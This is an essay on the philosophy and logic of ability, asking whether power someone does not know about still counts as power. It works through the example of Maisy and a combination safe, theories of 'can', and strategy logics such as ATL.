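# Whether Unknown or Unrecognized Abilities Count as Power

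## What would it mean to have power you do not know about?

Power, in one common sense, is the ability to bring things about. A person or an organization can have such an ability without knowing it, and philosophers, logicians and political theorists disagree about whether to call it power. The disagreement arises in debates about the meaning of "can" in the philosophy of action, and in theories of who holds power in a society. It also arises in ethics, because many philosophers hold that nobody ought to do what they cannot do, and so need to know what an ignorant person can do. Recently it has arisen in AI, because a trained model may be able to do things that nobody has yet seen it do.

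Maisy is standing in front of a safe that she wants to open, but she does not know the combination, which is 448-961-5237. The dial turns freely, her fingers work, and nothing would stop her from entering those ten digits. Can she open the safe?

One can argue that Maisy can open the safe, because opening it takes only dialing 448-961-5237, and she can dial that number just as she can dial any other. But if someone asked whether anybody in the office could open it, Maisy would mislead them by raising her hand, since she would have to guess among ten billion numbers. G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 that a person can do something exactly when she would do it if she tried. By that standard, Maisy almost certainly cannot open the safe.

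In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz (2020) discusses an example from a 1999 paper by Carlson, in which Maisy can turn the dial on a safe but doesn't know the combination. Schwarz thinks "Maisy can open the safe" has two readings. The "effective" reading requires only that something she can do would in fact open it, while the "transparent" reading also requires that she know what to do. The sentence is true on the effective reading and false on the transparent one. We tend to think first that it is false, partly because nearly everybody can turn a dial, so the effective reading tells us little about Maisy. The effective reading is more informative in another of Schwarz's examples, where Charley can play the *Moonlight Sonata* but doesn't know that it is Eddie's favorite piece. Few people can play it, so it is informative to hear that Charley can play Eddie's favorite piece. But if Eddie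 asks only for "my favorite", Charley won't know what to play.

### Power that nobody is using

The political theorist Keith Dowding calls the kind of ability at issue "outcome power", defined as "the ability of an actor to bring about or help bring about outcomes" (quoted in Lukes and Haglund 2005, *Power and Luck*). He distinguishes it from social power, which involves deliberately changing other people's incentives. In other words, an agent has outcome power over something it could bring about if it wanted to, whether or not it ever does.

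The last part of that definition is fairly uncontroversial. Dowding treats power as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which is fragile before anybody breaks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) draws the same comparison for abilities in general. A person who leaves her arm at her side is still able to raise it. Abizadeh's *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025) gives a political example. Victorian law gave John Stuart Mill a power over his wife that he deplored, perhaps refused to use, and could not get rid of without a change in the law. He still had that power, because he would have got his way if he had wanted to.

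Mill's example shows that having power is different from using it, so it would be a mistake to dismiss an unknown power merely because it will go unused. But Mill knew what the law allowed, so someone could accept his example and still insist that a person must know about a power to have it.

The problem is the phrase "should it want to". Abizadeh proposes testing whether an agent has power over a possible outcome by asking whether the outcome would come about if the agent came to favor it. Mill passes this test, but whether Maisy passes depends on what we suppose she favors. If she came to favor the safe's being open, she would start guessing and the safe would stay shut. If she came to favor entering 448-961-5237, perhaps because she liked the look of the number, she would be performing an act that happens to open the safe. The definition of outcome power fits either supposition.

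### Ability and opportunity

Philosophers also distinguish between specific and general abilities, which is easy to confuse with the distinction between knowing and not knowing. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racket and a ball has what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the *specific* ability to serve, meaning that she is in a position to do it here and now. If she is miles from any court and has no racket, she lacks that specific ability. But she is still trained, so she keeps the *general* ability, the competence that remains when she has no chance to use it.

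People shift between talking about general and non-general abilities without noticing. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, cites the philosopher Alfred Mele, who says he is able to golf but is not able to golf just now, because his office is too small to hold a golf course. The second remark does not contradict the first. If it did, we could not distinguish a golfer stuck at a desk from someone who had never learned the game.

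An unknown power may be a general ability or a specific one. "She doesn't know she can sing" is usually about a general ability, and "she doesn't know she can leave" is usually about a specific one. The distinction matters because someone may be well aware of her own competence without knowing that an opportunity to use it has just arisen.

Kittle adds that an ability can also be general in a different sense, by working across a wide range of conditions. He imagines several people who can memorize a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, "Philosophy by Numbers" by Orbital. Mary needs heavy metal, but any track will do, and Margot can use any music. All of them have the general ability even when no music is playing, yet Marvin's is much narrower than Margot's. Narrow abilities are easy to miss, because somebody with Mary's ability who had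 only ever tried in silence would sincerely say that she could not memorize a pack of cards, and she would have a record of failures to support this.

Maisy has the dexterity to open the safe, and it is right in front of her. J. L. Austin, whom Kittle quotes, thought that a person with both the ability and the opportunity "really actually fully can here and now" do the thing. Few people would say that of Maisy. According to Schwarz, she has the skill and the opportunity and lacks only information. One might reply that the information is part of the skill, so she lacks the general ability to open this safe. That may be right, but then lack of information can undercut general abilities as well as specific ones. Schwarz gives the example of Cyril, who does not know the first ten digits of π. Cyril can pronounce every numeral, in any order, and he needs no equipment or special occasion, but we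 would still normally say that he cannot recite the digits. Whether an agent knows enough is therefore a separate question from whether she has the opportunity, and it applies to both general and specific abilities.

### Three kinds of ignorance

"Not knowing about a power" can describe quite different states of mind.

Maisy's ignorance is *ignorance of how*: she does not know which action would produce the outcome. Someone facing a row of unlabeled light switches has the same problem. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz takes a medical example of this kind of ignorance from Frank Jackson. Jill is a physician treating a patient with a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve his symptoms without curing him. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot find out which is which. She knows that she can cure him, at least in the sense that one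 of the drugs within her reach would do it, but she does not know how. Given what she knows, she should settle for drug A.

*Ignorance that one can* means not knowing that the outcome is within reach, or wrongly denying it. In *Ability and possibility*, Schwarz describes Dotty, who is alone in a room with a single unlocked door. She is free to leave, but she stays because she believes, perhaps for good reasons, that the door is locked. She knows exactly how to open a door but wrongly believes that she would fail. Schwarz sees no relevant sense in which she cannot open it, and most readers will probably agree. This is striking given how readily people say that Maisy cannot open the safe.

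A less confident version of Dotty's mistake is common. Someone waking from surgery may be able to raise her arm but have no idea whether she can. Schwarz argues that we learn what we are able to do largely from experience. We try things and extend the results to similar cases, so a person who has lifted weights both lighter and heavier than 18 kilograms can be confident of lifting 18. We also watch people like ourselves succeed and fail. If we learn about our abilities this way, we should expect people to be wrong or unsure about abilities far from anything they have tried.

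Another case is *unawareness*, in which a person has never considered the action or the outcome and so has no belief about it either way. Kittle remarks that a British citizen is able to apply for a British passport whether or not they could fill in the form correctly. Suppose a woman is a British citizen through a parent, but has lived all her life in another country and has never thought about applying for a British passport. Someone could make her aware of the possibility by asking her about it, whereas Dotty already has an opinion and may argue with a person who tells her to try the door.

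A person may even be unaware of the outcome itself. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen understand his aims so well that they act on them without being told. When a police officer is building a case against him, they kill the officer, and the godfather never learns that the officer existed. Abizadeh thinks this shows the godfather's power, because his men would try to bring about whatever he came to want. Dowding, by contrast, calls it a kind of luck when people benefit without having to act.

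Jill knows that she can but not how, while Dotty knows how but not that she can. Schwarz also describes a version of Dotty's story in which she lacks both kinds of knowledge. The room now has three doors, and Dotty believes that all of them are locked, but one is not. She cannot test them, because trying a locked door would set off an alarm and lock the open one. Suppose a friend calls out that she can leave. In the room with one door, that is all she needs to know. In the room with three, it puts her in a position like Jill's, because she now knows that some choice would get her out but not which one.

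It also seems possible to have knowledge without ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a retired ski instructor who is no longer physically capable of skiing down the slopes but can still teach others to ski. We would naturally say that the instructor knows how to ski but can't do it. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that the instructor keeps the ability in a sense because they would still succeed in suitable circumstances. But the instructor still can't ski down the slopes now, so whatever knowledge contributes to power, it is not enough by itself.

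### Three possible answers

Perhaps power never requires knowledge, and depends only on what an agent's available actions would in fact produce. Dotty's case supports this view, since it would be odd if she could lose the power to leave a room by forming a false belief about the lock. Maisy's case is a problem for it, since the view implies that she has power over every combination safe she can reach, and that almost everybody else does too. A bank manager who knows the combination would then have no more power over the vault than a customer who could reach the dial. A defender can answer that the manager has more knowledge but no more power, though that would be a surprising conclusion.

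Perhaps power always requires knowledge, because having power means being in control of what happens, and a person who could succeed only by a fluke is not in control. This view gives the right answer about the bank manager, but its supporters must also say what the agent has to know. If she has to know that she would succeed, Dotty has no power to leave an unlocked room. If she only has to know what she would need to do, Dotty has that power, but Maisy and Jill lack theirs. And if she must at least have thought of the outcome, the godfather had no power over the officer's death, even though his henchmen arranged it entirely for his benefit.

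Perhaps "power" names more than one thing, and knowledge matters for some of them. *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021) separates a causal sense of ability from an epistemic one. An agent has the causal ability to bring about a result if some action she can perform guarantees it, but she lacks the epistemic ability if she does not know which action that is. Mele makes a related distinction between simple and intentional ability. A person who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, but had no control over the result.

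If we say that power is several things, we may seem to be agreeing with everybody, but Schwarz points out that the meanings multiply quickly. If "can" has an effective and a transparent reading, and each has a general, a specific and a merely circumstantial version, the word already has six senses, and ordinary speech suggests many more. It is hard to believe that a short, common word just happens to have them all. So we also need to explain what these senses have in common, and which one we mean when we ask whether Maisy can open the safe.

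## Can you open a safe if you do not know the combination?

One thing that the different senses of "can" might have in common is possibility. David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer proposed in the 1970s that a person can do something when her doing it is compatible with the relevant facts about her and her situation. Philosophers usually spell this out with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. A world is "accessible" if it agrees with the actual one on whatever facts we are holding fixed, and the possibility analysis is then:

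*S* can do *A* if and only if *S* does *A* in at least one accessible world.

This analysis works even where there is no agent. Kratzer's example is "Hydrangeas can grow here", which means roughly that the soil and climate allow hydrangeas. The analysis also explains how one sentence can mean many things. Schwarz imagines that Charley, the pianist, is on an Arctic expedition without a piano. Charley can play the piano if we hold only his training fixed, but not if we also hold fixed that there is no piano.

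On this analysis, Maisy can open the safe. Nothing about her fingers or the dial rules out her entering 448-961-5237, so in some accessible world she enters it and the safe opens.

It is hard to avoid this result by holding more facts fixed. Even if we hold fixed that Maisy doesn't know the combination, there are worlds where she happens to dial it anyway, and she opens the safe in every world where she dials it. Schwarz sees no natural way to choose the accessible worlds so that she can dial the combination but can't open the safe.

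The philosopher Anthony Kenny raised a similar problem in the 1970s. If a shuffled deck of cards is lying face down, you can certainly draw a card that is either red or black, but it seems that you can't draw a red one on request, or a black one on request. The possibility analysis does not allow this combination, because any world where you draw a red or black card is either one where you draw a red card or one where you draw a black card. Switching to a weaker logic doesn't help, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even the weakest standard logic of possibility contains the principle that Kenny rejects.

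### What if she tried?

G. E. Moore's conditional analysis, which David Hume had more or less suggested in 1748, does better here:

*S* can do *A* if and only if *S* would do *A* if *S* tried to do *A*.

Maisy would dial 448-961-5237 if she tried to, but if she tried to open the safe, she would only be guessing. So she can dial the number but can't open the safe. The possibility analysis could not produce both of these answers.

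But the analysis gives the wrong results in other cases. Suppose the first number Maisy would try happens to be the right one, 448-961-5237. Then she would open the safe if she tried, so according to Moore she can open it, although she knows no more about the combination than before. Keith Lehrer described a man with a pathological aversion to red candy. He would take a piece if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to. J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses an easy putt. He tried and failed, so it's false that he would have holed it if he had tried, but he may be right to kick himself because he could have.

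In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) gives an example closer to Maisy's. A woman takes an elevator without knowing that its wires are crossed, so the button for the second floor leads to the third and vice versa. If she tried to go to the second floor, she would end up on the third. Yet it would be very odd to say that she might go to the second floor but can't. So we don't conclude that she is unable to get there, even though she doesn't know how.

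Moore's analysis is closer to the possibility analysis than it looks. On the standard theory of conditionals, what Maisy would do if she tried is what she does in the most similar possible world where she tries. So Moore also judges her ability by what she does in a possible world, but he considers only that one.

### What Maisy would have to know

Schwarz starts from a simple picture of action in which an agent makes a decision, the decision produces an intention, and the intention causes the act. Something is under her "volitional control" if she could have formed some intention that would have caused her to do it. Intentions that are psychologically out of reach don't count, so a person with severe arachnophobia may be unable to pick up a spider. His first analysis of "can", which he calls Analysis 1, has two clauses:

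- *S* can do *A* **effectively** if and only if there is an intention available to her that would cause her to do *A*.
- *S* can do *A* **transparently** if and only if there is an intention available to her such that (i) it would cause her to do *A*, and (ii) she knows that it would, provided that doing *A* is under her volitional control.

Maisy passes the effective test because she could intend to dial 448-961-5237. She fails the transparent test at (ii) because there is no particular intention that she knows would open the safe. She knows only that some intention or other would open it. Philosophers call this knowledge *de dicto*, and the knowledge she lacks *de re*.

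The first ten digits of π show why it helps to bring in knowledge. Somebody could have set Maisy's safe to a different combination, so in some possible worlds dialing 448-961-5237 doesn't open it. But the digits of π could not have been different, so in every possible world where Cyril recites 3141592653, he also recites the first ten digits of π. If his abilities depend only on which possible worlds he does these things in, he must be able to do both or neither. Yet it seems that he can recite the sequence but can't recite the first ten digits of π. On the transparent reading that's right, because he knows how to do the first but not the second.

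Schwarz notes that "Maisy can open the safe" is ambiguous in the same way as the claim that Charley can play Eddie's favorite piece, and Maisy's trouble isn't that she fails to recognize the safe. So the ambiguity doesn't seem to come from using a description the person might not recognize, such as "Eddie's favorite piece", even though that would fit Charley's case, where "Eddie's favorite piece is something Charley can play" sounds plainly true.

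The effective reading comes naturally in some ordinary sentences. People who say "Usain Bolt can run 100 meters in 9.58 seconds" mean that he can do something that amounts to running 100 meters in that time, not that he can choose to run at exactly that average speed.

### Having an ability that you deny

The second clause includes "provided that" because of Dotty, who believes that nothing she could decide would open her unlocked door. Without the proviso, she would lack the transparent ability to open it, so there would be a sense in which she can't, which Schwarz denies. With the proviso, she only has to know that *if* she can open the door, deciding to open it would open it, and she does know that.

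So an agent can have a transparent ability without knowing that she has it, and even while sincerely denying that she does. But the method must be transparent to her, so she lacks the ability if she doesn't know how to perform the action.

The proviso doesn't help in Maisy's case, because she already knows that opening the safe is under her volitional control, in the sense that one of the numbers she could dial would open it. It doesn't help in Dotty's case either, because learning that she can leave the room would not tell her which of the three doors to choose.

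Cases of unawareness are less clear. One example is the woman who is a British citizen through a parent and has never thought about applying for a passport. It is uncertain whether she knows that if she can apply, then deciding to apply would work, and whether the intention to apply is available to her when she has never considered it. Schwarz does not try to say exactly what makes an intention available, so his analysis doesn't settle whether she has the transparent ability.

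Schwarz also has doubts about how much the agent must know. Suppose someone wires Maisy to a brain scanner, which signals that she is about to open the safe as soon as it detects an intention to dial 448-961-5237. If she formed that intention, she would open the safe knowingly. But the scanner doesn't seem to make her any more able to open it, because she learns that the combination is right only after she has chosen it. He therefore offers a second analysis, on which the decision itself has to give her good reason to believe she will succeed, again provided that success is under her control.

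You can have good reason to believe something without knowing it. If you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, and you have every reason to trust it, you can tell the time according to the second analysis but not the first. Schwarz would even say that Cyril can recite the digits of π if he gives the correct sequence a 40 percent chance and every other sequence a much lower one.

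### Which actions count as options?

In 2017 Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan proposed an "act conditional analysis", which repairs Moore's analysis by allowing for cases where an agent does one thing by trying to do another. On this analysis, *S* can do *A* if there is some "practically available" action *B* such that *S* would do *A* if she tried to do *B*. The woman in the elevator can go to the second floor because she would get there if she tried to go to the third.

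Whether Maisy can open the safe then depends on which actions we count as available. If her options are opening the safe and leaving it alone, she almost certainly can't open it. If they include dialing each of the ten billion numbers, she can. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan attribute this difference to how much information we include in describing her situation. Normally an action counts as available only if the agent knows, given that description, that it is a way to reach the goal. The description can be limited to what she knows, or it can include all the facts, including the combination.

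They compare this to an ambiguity in "ought". Given what Jill the physician knows, she ought to give drug A, but given all the facts, she ought to give whichever drug is the cure. Schwarz replies that "can" behaves differently. "If drug B is the cure, Jill ought to give drug B" sounds fine, because the "if" adds to the information we are considering. But "If the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" still sounds false. The contrast seems real, though it depends on a fine judgment about how the sentences sound.

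His other objection is that an ability in the strong sense can depend on facts that nobody in the conversation knows. Dotty can open her door even if the person describing her also thinks it is locked. This objection seems less damaging, because the act conditional analysis also makes her ability depend on what would happen if she tried the door.

Another objection is that what makes an action practically available is itself a kind of ability. Kearl and Wallace argue in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality* that the best conditional accounts assume the ability to perform basic actions, which is acceptable in a theory of what "can" means but not in an explanation of what abilities are. This matters little in Maisy's case, since everyone grants that she can turn the dial.

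### Lucky guesses

Suppose Maisy dials a number at random and the safe opens. In Mele's terms, she had the simple ability to open it but not the intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Mandelkern argues that no sense of "able" requires that sort of control.

His evidence comes from judgments of probability. Five-year-old Susie hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. If someone asks for the chance that she will be able to hit it on her next throw, the natural answer is 0.1 percent. But if being able to hit it required control, we could be certain that she won't be able to.

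Maybe people who answer this way are estimating the chance that she *will* hit it. Mandelkern separates "will" from "can" with the example of Ginger, a basketball player who makes 10 percent of her free throws. There is a 20 percent chance that her coach will pick her to shoot. The chance that she will make the free throw is therefore 2 percent, but the chance that she can make it still seems to be 10 percent.

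If Maisy gets one attempt, the same reasoning gives her a one in ten billion chance of being able to open the safe. On another reading the chance is 1, since one of the numbers she can dial is certain to work. Mandelkern discusses a similar case in which a pilot, Jim, faces ten buttons, exactly one of which engages the autopilot. The chance that Jim can engage it seems to be either 0.1 or 1. The act conditional analysis also predicts readings in between. If we group the buttons into pairs, for example, trying the right pair would succeed half the time, so the chance should be 0.5, but nobody seems to interpret "Jim can engage the autopilot" that way. Mandelkern suggests that we divide an agent's options either as coarsely or as finely as possible, which would explain why Maisy's case has two readings instead of a range.

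This is a problem for the transparent reading. If "able" can mean "transparently able", then this sentence could be true, "There is no chance that Maisy will be able to open the safe, but she might open it." It sounds like a contradiction. Schwarz admits that it is also odd to say that Maisy wasn't able to open the safe but did open it. He points out that past-tense ability claims often imply that the person did the thing, but the sentence about what Maisy might do is not in the past tense. Mandelkern's polling was informal, and people are often bad at probability. Still, these examples suggest that a lucky success counts toward being able to do something, at least on a single occasion, though one lucky throw would not give Susie a general ability to hit bullseyes.

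Chance raises a problem for the effective reading. In a blog post, *Ability, control, and chance* (2021), Schwarz accepts that he can effectively beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, since he only has to move the pieces in a certain way. He is less sure about a machine that throws darts in a genuinely random direction. If Bob never presses the button, there may be no fact about where the dart would have gone, so it is unclear whether he was able to hit the bullseye by pressing it. Similarly, it would be strange to say that a program that prints random symbols can translate *War and Peace*.

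Maisy's safe is different because its combination is set before she touches the dial. If the safe chose its combination at random after she finished dialing, no particular number would have opened it, and it would be much harder to say that she could open it, even effectively.

### The cool chord

*Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) defends a "success view", on which an agent can do something if she does it in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. One lucky guess is therefore not enough, but Jaster noticed that ignorance is a problem for this view too.

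Klaus can easily play a C minor chord, which he thinks of as "the cool chord", but he thinks "C minor" is the name of the D minor chord. So if he intends to play C minor, he plays D minor. Ela can cycle from Warsaw to Breslau, but she believes "Breslau" is the German word for Belgium, so if she sets out for Breslau, she will head for the wrong place. Jaster calls these cases "impairments by ignorance". In another case, Karl can chat casually with the president of the United States only because he doesn't recognize him, and he would lose this ability if he found out who he was talking to.

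Jaster solves this by distinguishing two ways of intending to do something. Klaus never succeeds when he intends *de dicto* to play C minor, that is, when he would describe his aim as "playing C minor". But playing the cool chord is playing C minor, so whenever he intends to play the cool chord, he intends *de re* to play C minor, and then he succeeds. Jaster contrasts this with someone who always fails when she tries to do a handstand, but does a perfect one when she tries to kick her feet through the wall. Kicking at a wall is a different action from doing a handstand, so she has less control over the result than Klaus has over his chord.

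If dialing 448-961-5237 is the same act as opening this safe, then Maisy intends *de re* to open the safe whenever she intends to dial that number, and she nearly always succeeds. That would make her as able as Klaus, which is hard to believe. Klaus plays the cool chord because he likes it, while Maisy has no reason to pick that number over billions of others. The success view leaves out this difference because it covers only situations in which an agent has the right intention, not how likely she is to form it.

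### Is knowing how part of being able?

If Maisy lacks only the knowledge of how to open the safe, it matters whether such knowledge is part of ability. In 1949 Gilbert Ryle argued, roughly, that knowing how to do something is being able to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. On their view, knowing how to ski is knowing, of some way of skiing, that it is a way for you to ski.

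Both views can explain why Maisy doesn't know how to open the safe, but Ryle's can do so only if "able" has the stronger meaning. Maisy is effectively able to open the safe, so she would know how to open it if effective ability were enough for knowing how.

The act conditional analysis suggests that even effective ability involves a little knowledge. Maisy knows that if the combination is 448-961-5237, then dialing that number will open the safe. Someone who had never seen a combination lock might not even know that.

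Knowing how to do something is not sufficient for being able to do it either, at least if a retired ski instructor who can no longer ski still knows how. Boylan proposed in 2024 that "knows how" has two readings, only one of which implies ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether any existing theory can explain both.

Knowing how to do something can also be very different from having a skill. Many philosophers think that skills take practice, and some add that a skilled person must be able to adapt to changing circumstances. Maisy needs neither practice nor adaptability to open the safe. Anyone who knew the combination could enable her to open it by reading out ten digits, but nobody could teach her to play the *Moonlight Sonata* that way.

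### One meaning or several?

These analyses all agree that Maisy can dial the number, and that she could open the safe if somebody told her the combination. None of them implies that Dotty is unable to open her door merely because she believes it is locked. They disagree about whether Maisy is able to open the safe when one of her options would open it but she can't tell which.

"Can" is probably not simply ambiguous, like "bank", because many languages use the same words for abilities and for other kinds of possibility, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the meanings were unrelated. The ambiguity might instead lie in "open the safe", which could mean either opening it somehow or opening it knowingly. Schwarz objects that "Maisy opened the safe" would then have a reading on which it is false if she opened it by luck, and it has no such reading.

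Schwarz himself thinks "can" always expresses possibility, and context determines which ways of doing something count. He compares Maisy to Tallulah, whose left arm is paralyzed. Tallulah can lift that arm with her right hand, but we would normally say she can't move it, because we mean moving it with its own muscles. Similarly, when we say Maisy can't open the safe, we mean she can't open it except by luck. Schwarz doesn't claim to know exactly how context does this. Kaufmann (2026), in *Perspectives on possibility modals*, also proposes a single meaning. It yields a stronger reading when we have in mind actions under someone's control, and otherwise amounts to ordinary compatibility with the facts.

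Context-dependence seems more plausible than ambiguity, since it explains why we use "can" for both hydrangeas and safes. It may also explain why philosophers' judgments about Maisy are unstable. Schwarz reports that the longer he thinks about sentences like "Maisy can open the safe", the more inclined he is to call them true. He suggests this is because dropping a restriction on what counts is easier than bringing it back.

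## How is having a winning plan different from knowing which plan wins?

Logicians can define several kinds of ability, give each its own symbol, and prove which kinds imply which others, without settling what the English word "can" means. Much of this work comes from computer science, where people ran into Maisy's problem when they tried to write programs that make plans.

In 1969 two AI researchers, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, tried to state the rules for opening safes in formal logic. For a safe with a key, they could say that if you are at the safe and have the key that fits it, using the key opens it. They found no parallel rule for combination safes, because it isn't clear what it means to "have" the number 34125. So they added a special term for a person's idea of the combination. Anyone can dial their own idea of the combination, and if the idea is correct, the safe opens. McCarthy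 and Hayes admitted this was ad hoc. They needed another special term for a person's idea of a telephone number, and presumably would have needed one for everything else a plan might depend on.

Robert Moore (not the Moore who analyzed "can" in 1912) gave a more general account in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985). He noticed that most planning programs assumed an agent could achieve a goal whenever some action it was physically able to perform would achieve it. Moore thought the agent also has to know which action to take. Someone may know that dialing the combination would open the safe without knowing which numbers to dial. He thought the same was true even of moving blocks around a table. A robot given the command "Move my favorite block back to its original position" can't carry it out if it doesn't know which block that is.

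In simplified notation, with K for "the agent knows that", Moore's basic condition for being able to achieve *P* by performing *ACT* is:

∃*x* K(*x* is the action *ACT*, and performing *ACT* would make *P* true)

The symbol "∃*x*" means "there is an *x* such that". In Moore's formula it comes before the K, so the agent must know *de re* which action would open the safe. If the K came first, the agent would only need to know *de dicto* that some action would open it, which Maisy already knows. According to Moore, knowing what an action is means having a description that the agent can execute directly, much as a computer executes a program. "Dial 448-961-5237" is a description of that kind, but "dial the combination" isn't, unless you know the combination.

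Requiring an agent to know every step of a long plan in advance would be too strict. So Moore adds that it is enough for the agent to know the first step, and to know that after taking it they will be able to complete the rest. If Maisy knows that the combination is on a piece of paper in her pocket, she can open the safe even though she hasn't read the paper yet.

### Strategies

Moore's definition covers one agent acting alone. In the 1990s Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced *alternating-time temporal logic*, or ATL, which deals with several agents who may work against one another.

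An ATL model is like the rules of a board game. It consists of a set of *states*, the *actions* available to each agent in each state, and a rule that determines the next state once everybody has chosen an action. A *strategy* is a plan that covers every state that might come up. The formula ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group *A* have strategies that guarantee φ, whatever everybody else does. Usually φ is about the future. X*p* means that *p* will be true in the next state, F*p* that it is true now or will be at some later time, and G*p* that it is true now and always will be.

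For example, *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2017) describes a voter and a coercer. The voter chooses one of two candidates. When she leaves the polling station, she either gives the coercer proof of how she voted or refuses to, and then he either punishes her or leaves her alone. The coercer can't make her vote for the first candidate, but he can guarantee that she will either vote that way or be punished, by punishing her unless she proves she voted for the first candidate. So the voter has no strategy that guarantees she will avoid both.

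If the voter refuses to provide proof, the coercer won't know how she voted. This doesn't weaken his power over her, because he plans to punish her for refusing however she voted. Maisy's ignorance is a bigger problem for her, because what she ought to do depends on what she doesn't know.

### Plans that an ignorant agent can follow

Logicians represent ignorance by adding a relation between the states that an agent cannot tell apart. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every state she can't tell apart from the actual one. We can think of these as the states she considers possible.

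We also have to restrict which strategies count. "Dial 448-961-5237 if that is the combination, and otherwise dial whatever the combination is" is a strategy by the original definition and is sure to open the safe, but Maisy can't follow it because she doesn't know which state she is in. A *uniform strategy* prescribes the same action in all the states that the agent can't tell apart. In symbols, if *q* ~ *q′* then σ(*q*) = σ(*q′*), where *q* ~ *q′* means that the agent can't tell *q* from *q′*, and σ(*q*) is the action that strategy σ prescribes in *q*. Jamroga and colleagues describe an agent with a non-uniform winning strategy as someone who might succeed if she could make lucky guesses along the way.

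However, a uniform strategy can also succeed by luck. "Dial 448-961-5237 no matter what" is uniform, and it opens Maisy's safe. So we still need to decide in which states a strategy has to work. Let *q* be the actual state, let *q′* stand for any state that the agent considers possible (including *q* itself), and let σ stand for any uniform strategy. We can say that σ "wins" from a state if φ is guaranteed when the agent follows σ from there. There are then three things we could mean by saying that she can bring about φ:

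- Objective ability: ∃σ (σ wins from *q*). Some plan would in fact work.
- Knowing *de dicto* that a plan would work: ∀*q′* ∃σ (σ wins from *q′*). In each state she considers possible, some plan or other would work.
- Knowing *de re* of a plan that it would work, also called subjective ability: ∃σ ∀*q′* (σ wins from *q′*). A single plan would work in every state she considers possible.

The symbol "∀*q′*" means "for every *q′*", so the second and third definitions differ only in the order of two symbols. An agent who meets one of the three definitions also meets any earlier ones, but doesn't necessarily meet the later ones. Objective ability corresponds roughly to Schwarz's effective ability, and subjective ability to his transparent ability. Knight and Maubert (2019) point out in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* that the many versions of ATL for agents with limited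 information differ largely in which of these they adopt and in how much agents can remember.

Putting the knowledge symbol K in front of a symbol for objective ability expresses only *de dicto* knowledge, so this combination does not define knowing how. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023) mentions this kind of difficulty as the main criticism of earlier work, and uses a separate symbol for knowing how that it does not define in terms of knowing that.

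### A safe with two possible codes

Suppose Maisy finds a note that narrows the combination down to two numbers, A and B. The right one is A. She gets only one try, because a wrong number will lock the safe for good.

| | The combination is A | The combination is B |
|---|---|---|
| Maisy dials A | The safe opens | The safe locks for good |
| Maisy dials B | The safe locks for good | The safe opens |

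Maisy has the objective ability to open the safe, because dialing A would open it. She also knows *de dicto* that she has a winning plan, since each column has a winning number. But neither row has "opens" in both columns, so there is no plan she knows *de re* to be winning.

Lorini, Troquard and colleagues give an example with the same structure in *Grounding Power on Actions and Mental Attitudes*. An agent faces two doors and knows that there is treasure behind one of them, but not which one. They deny that the agent has the power to get the treasure. By their definition, you have the power to achieve a result only if there is an action such that, if you chose it, you would correctly believe you were achieving that result. They also say that a thief must know a safe's combination to have the power to open it.

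They prove that, on this definition, an agent has a power if and only if she correctly believes that she has it. So she could not have a power without believing she has it. That is hard to accept in the case of Dotty, who wrongly thinks her door is locked. The definition also seems too generous, because it requires only correct belief, not knowledge. If a baseless hunch made Maisy certain that the combination was A, she would have the power to open the safe, and she would lose it if she stopped trusting the hunch.

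If wrong numbers do no harm, however, Maisy can dial A and, if the safe stays shut, dial B. She knows this works whichever number is right, so she has the subjective ability to get the safe open eventually (F*open*), though not on her next move (X*open*).

This plan depends on memory. If wrong numbers have no effect, the safe is in the same state after a failed attempt as before. A plan based only on the present state would therefore have to prescribe the same number every time, and Maisy might dial B forever when the combination was A. Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues (2020), in *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information*, instead define strategies in terms of whole histories. Two histories look the same to an agent if they are equally long, she did the same things in both, and at each step she couldn't tell the states apart. "The safe is shut and I haven't tried anything"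 is a different history from "the safe is shut and I have tried A", so a uniform strategy can prescribe A after the first and B after the second. Robert Moore's definition gives the same answer, because Maisy knows her first step and knows that after it she will either have an open safe or know what to dial.

The same reasoning applies to Maisy's original safe, provided there is no penalty for wrong numbers. She could dial all ten billion combinations in order, and one of them would work. At ten seconds each, this could take more than 3,000 years, but F*open* has no deadline and doesn't account for the effort of searching.

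Objective ability also depends on when somebody sets the combination. Suppose that Maisy's colleague will choose between A and B tonight, and that she will get one try tomorrow without knowing what he chose. Today she lacks even the objective ability to open the safe, because no uniform plan would work against both choices. If he chooses A, she wakes up with that ability, since dialing A would now work. Yet she has gained no skill and learned nothing about which combination is right. It is hard to believe that her power over the safe has grown overnight, which is a reason to doubt that objective ability is all we mean by power.

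The subjective reading also has an odd consequence. Belardinelli and colleagues show that, on this reading, an agent can ensure something that is already true if and only if she knows that it is true. If the safe were already open in a dark room, Maisy could not "ensure" that it was open now unless she knew that it was. This seems harmless in a logic of planning, but we wouldn't normally say that a person who cannot fail at something must know about it.

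### Seeing to it that something happens

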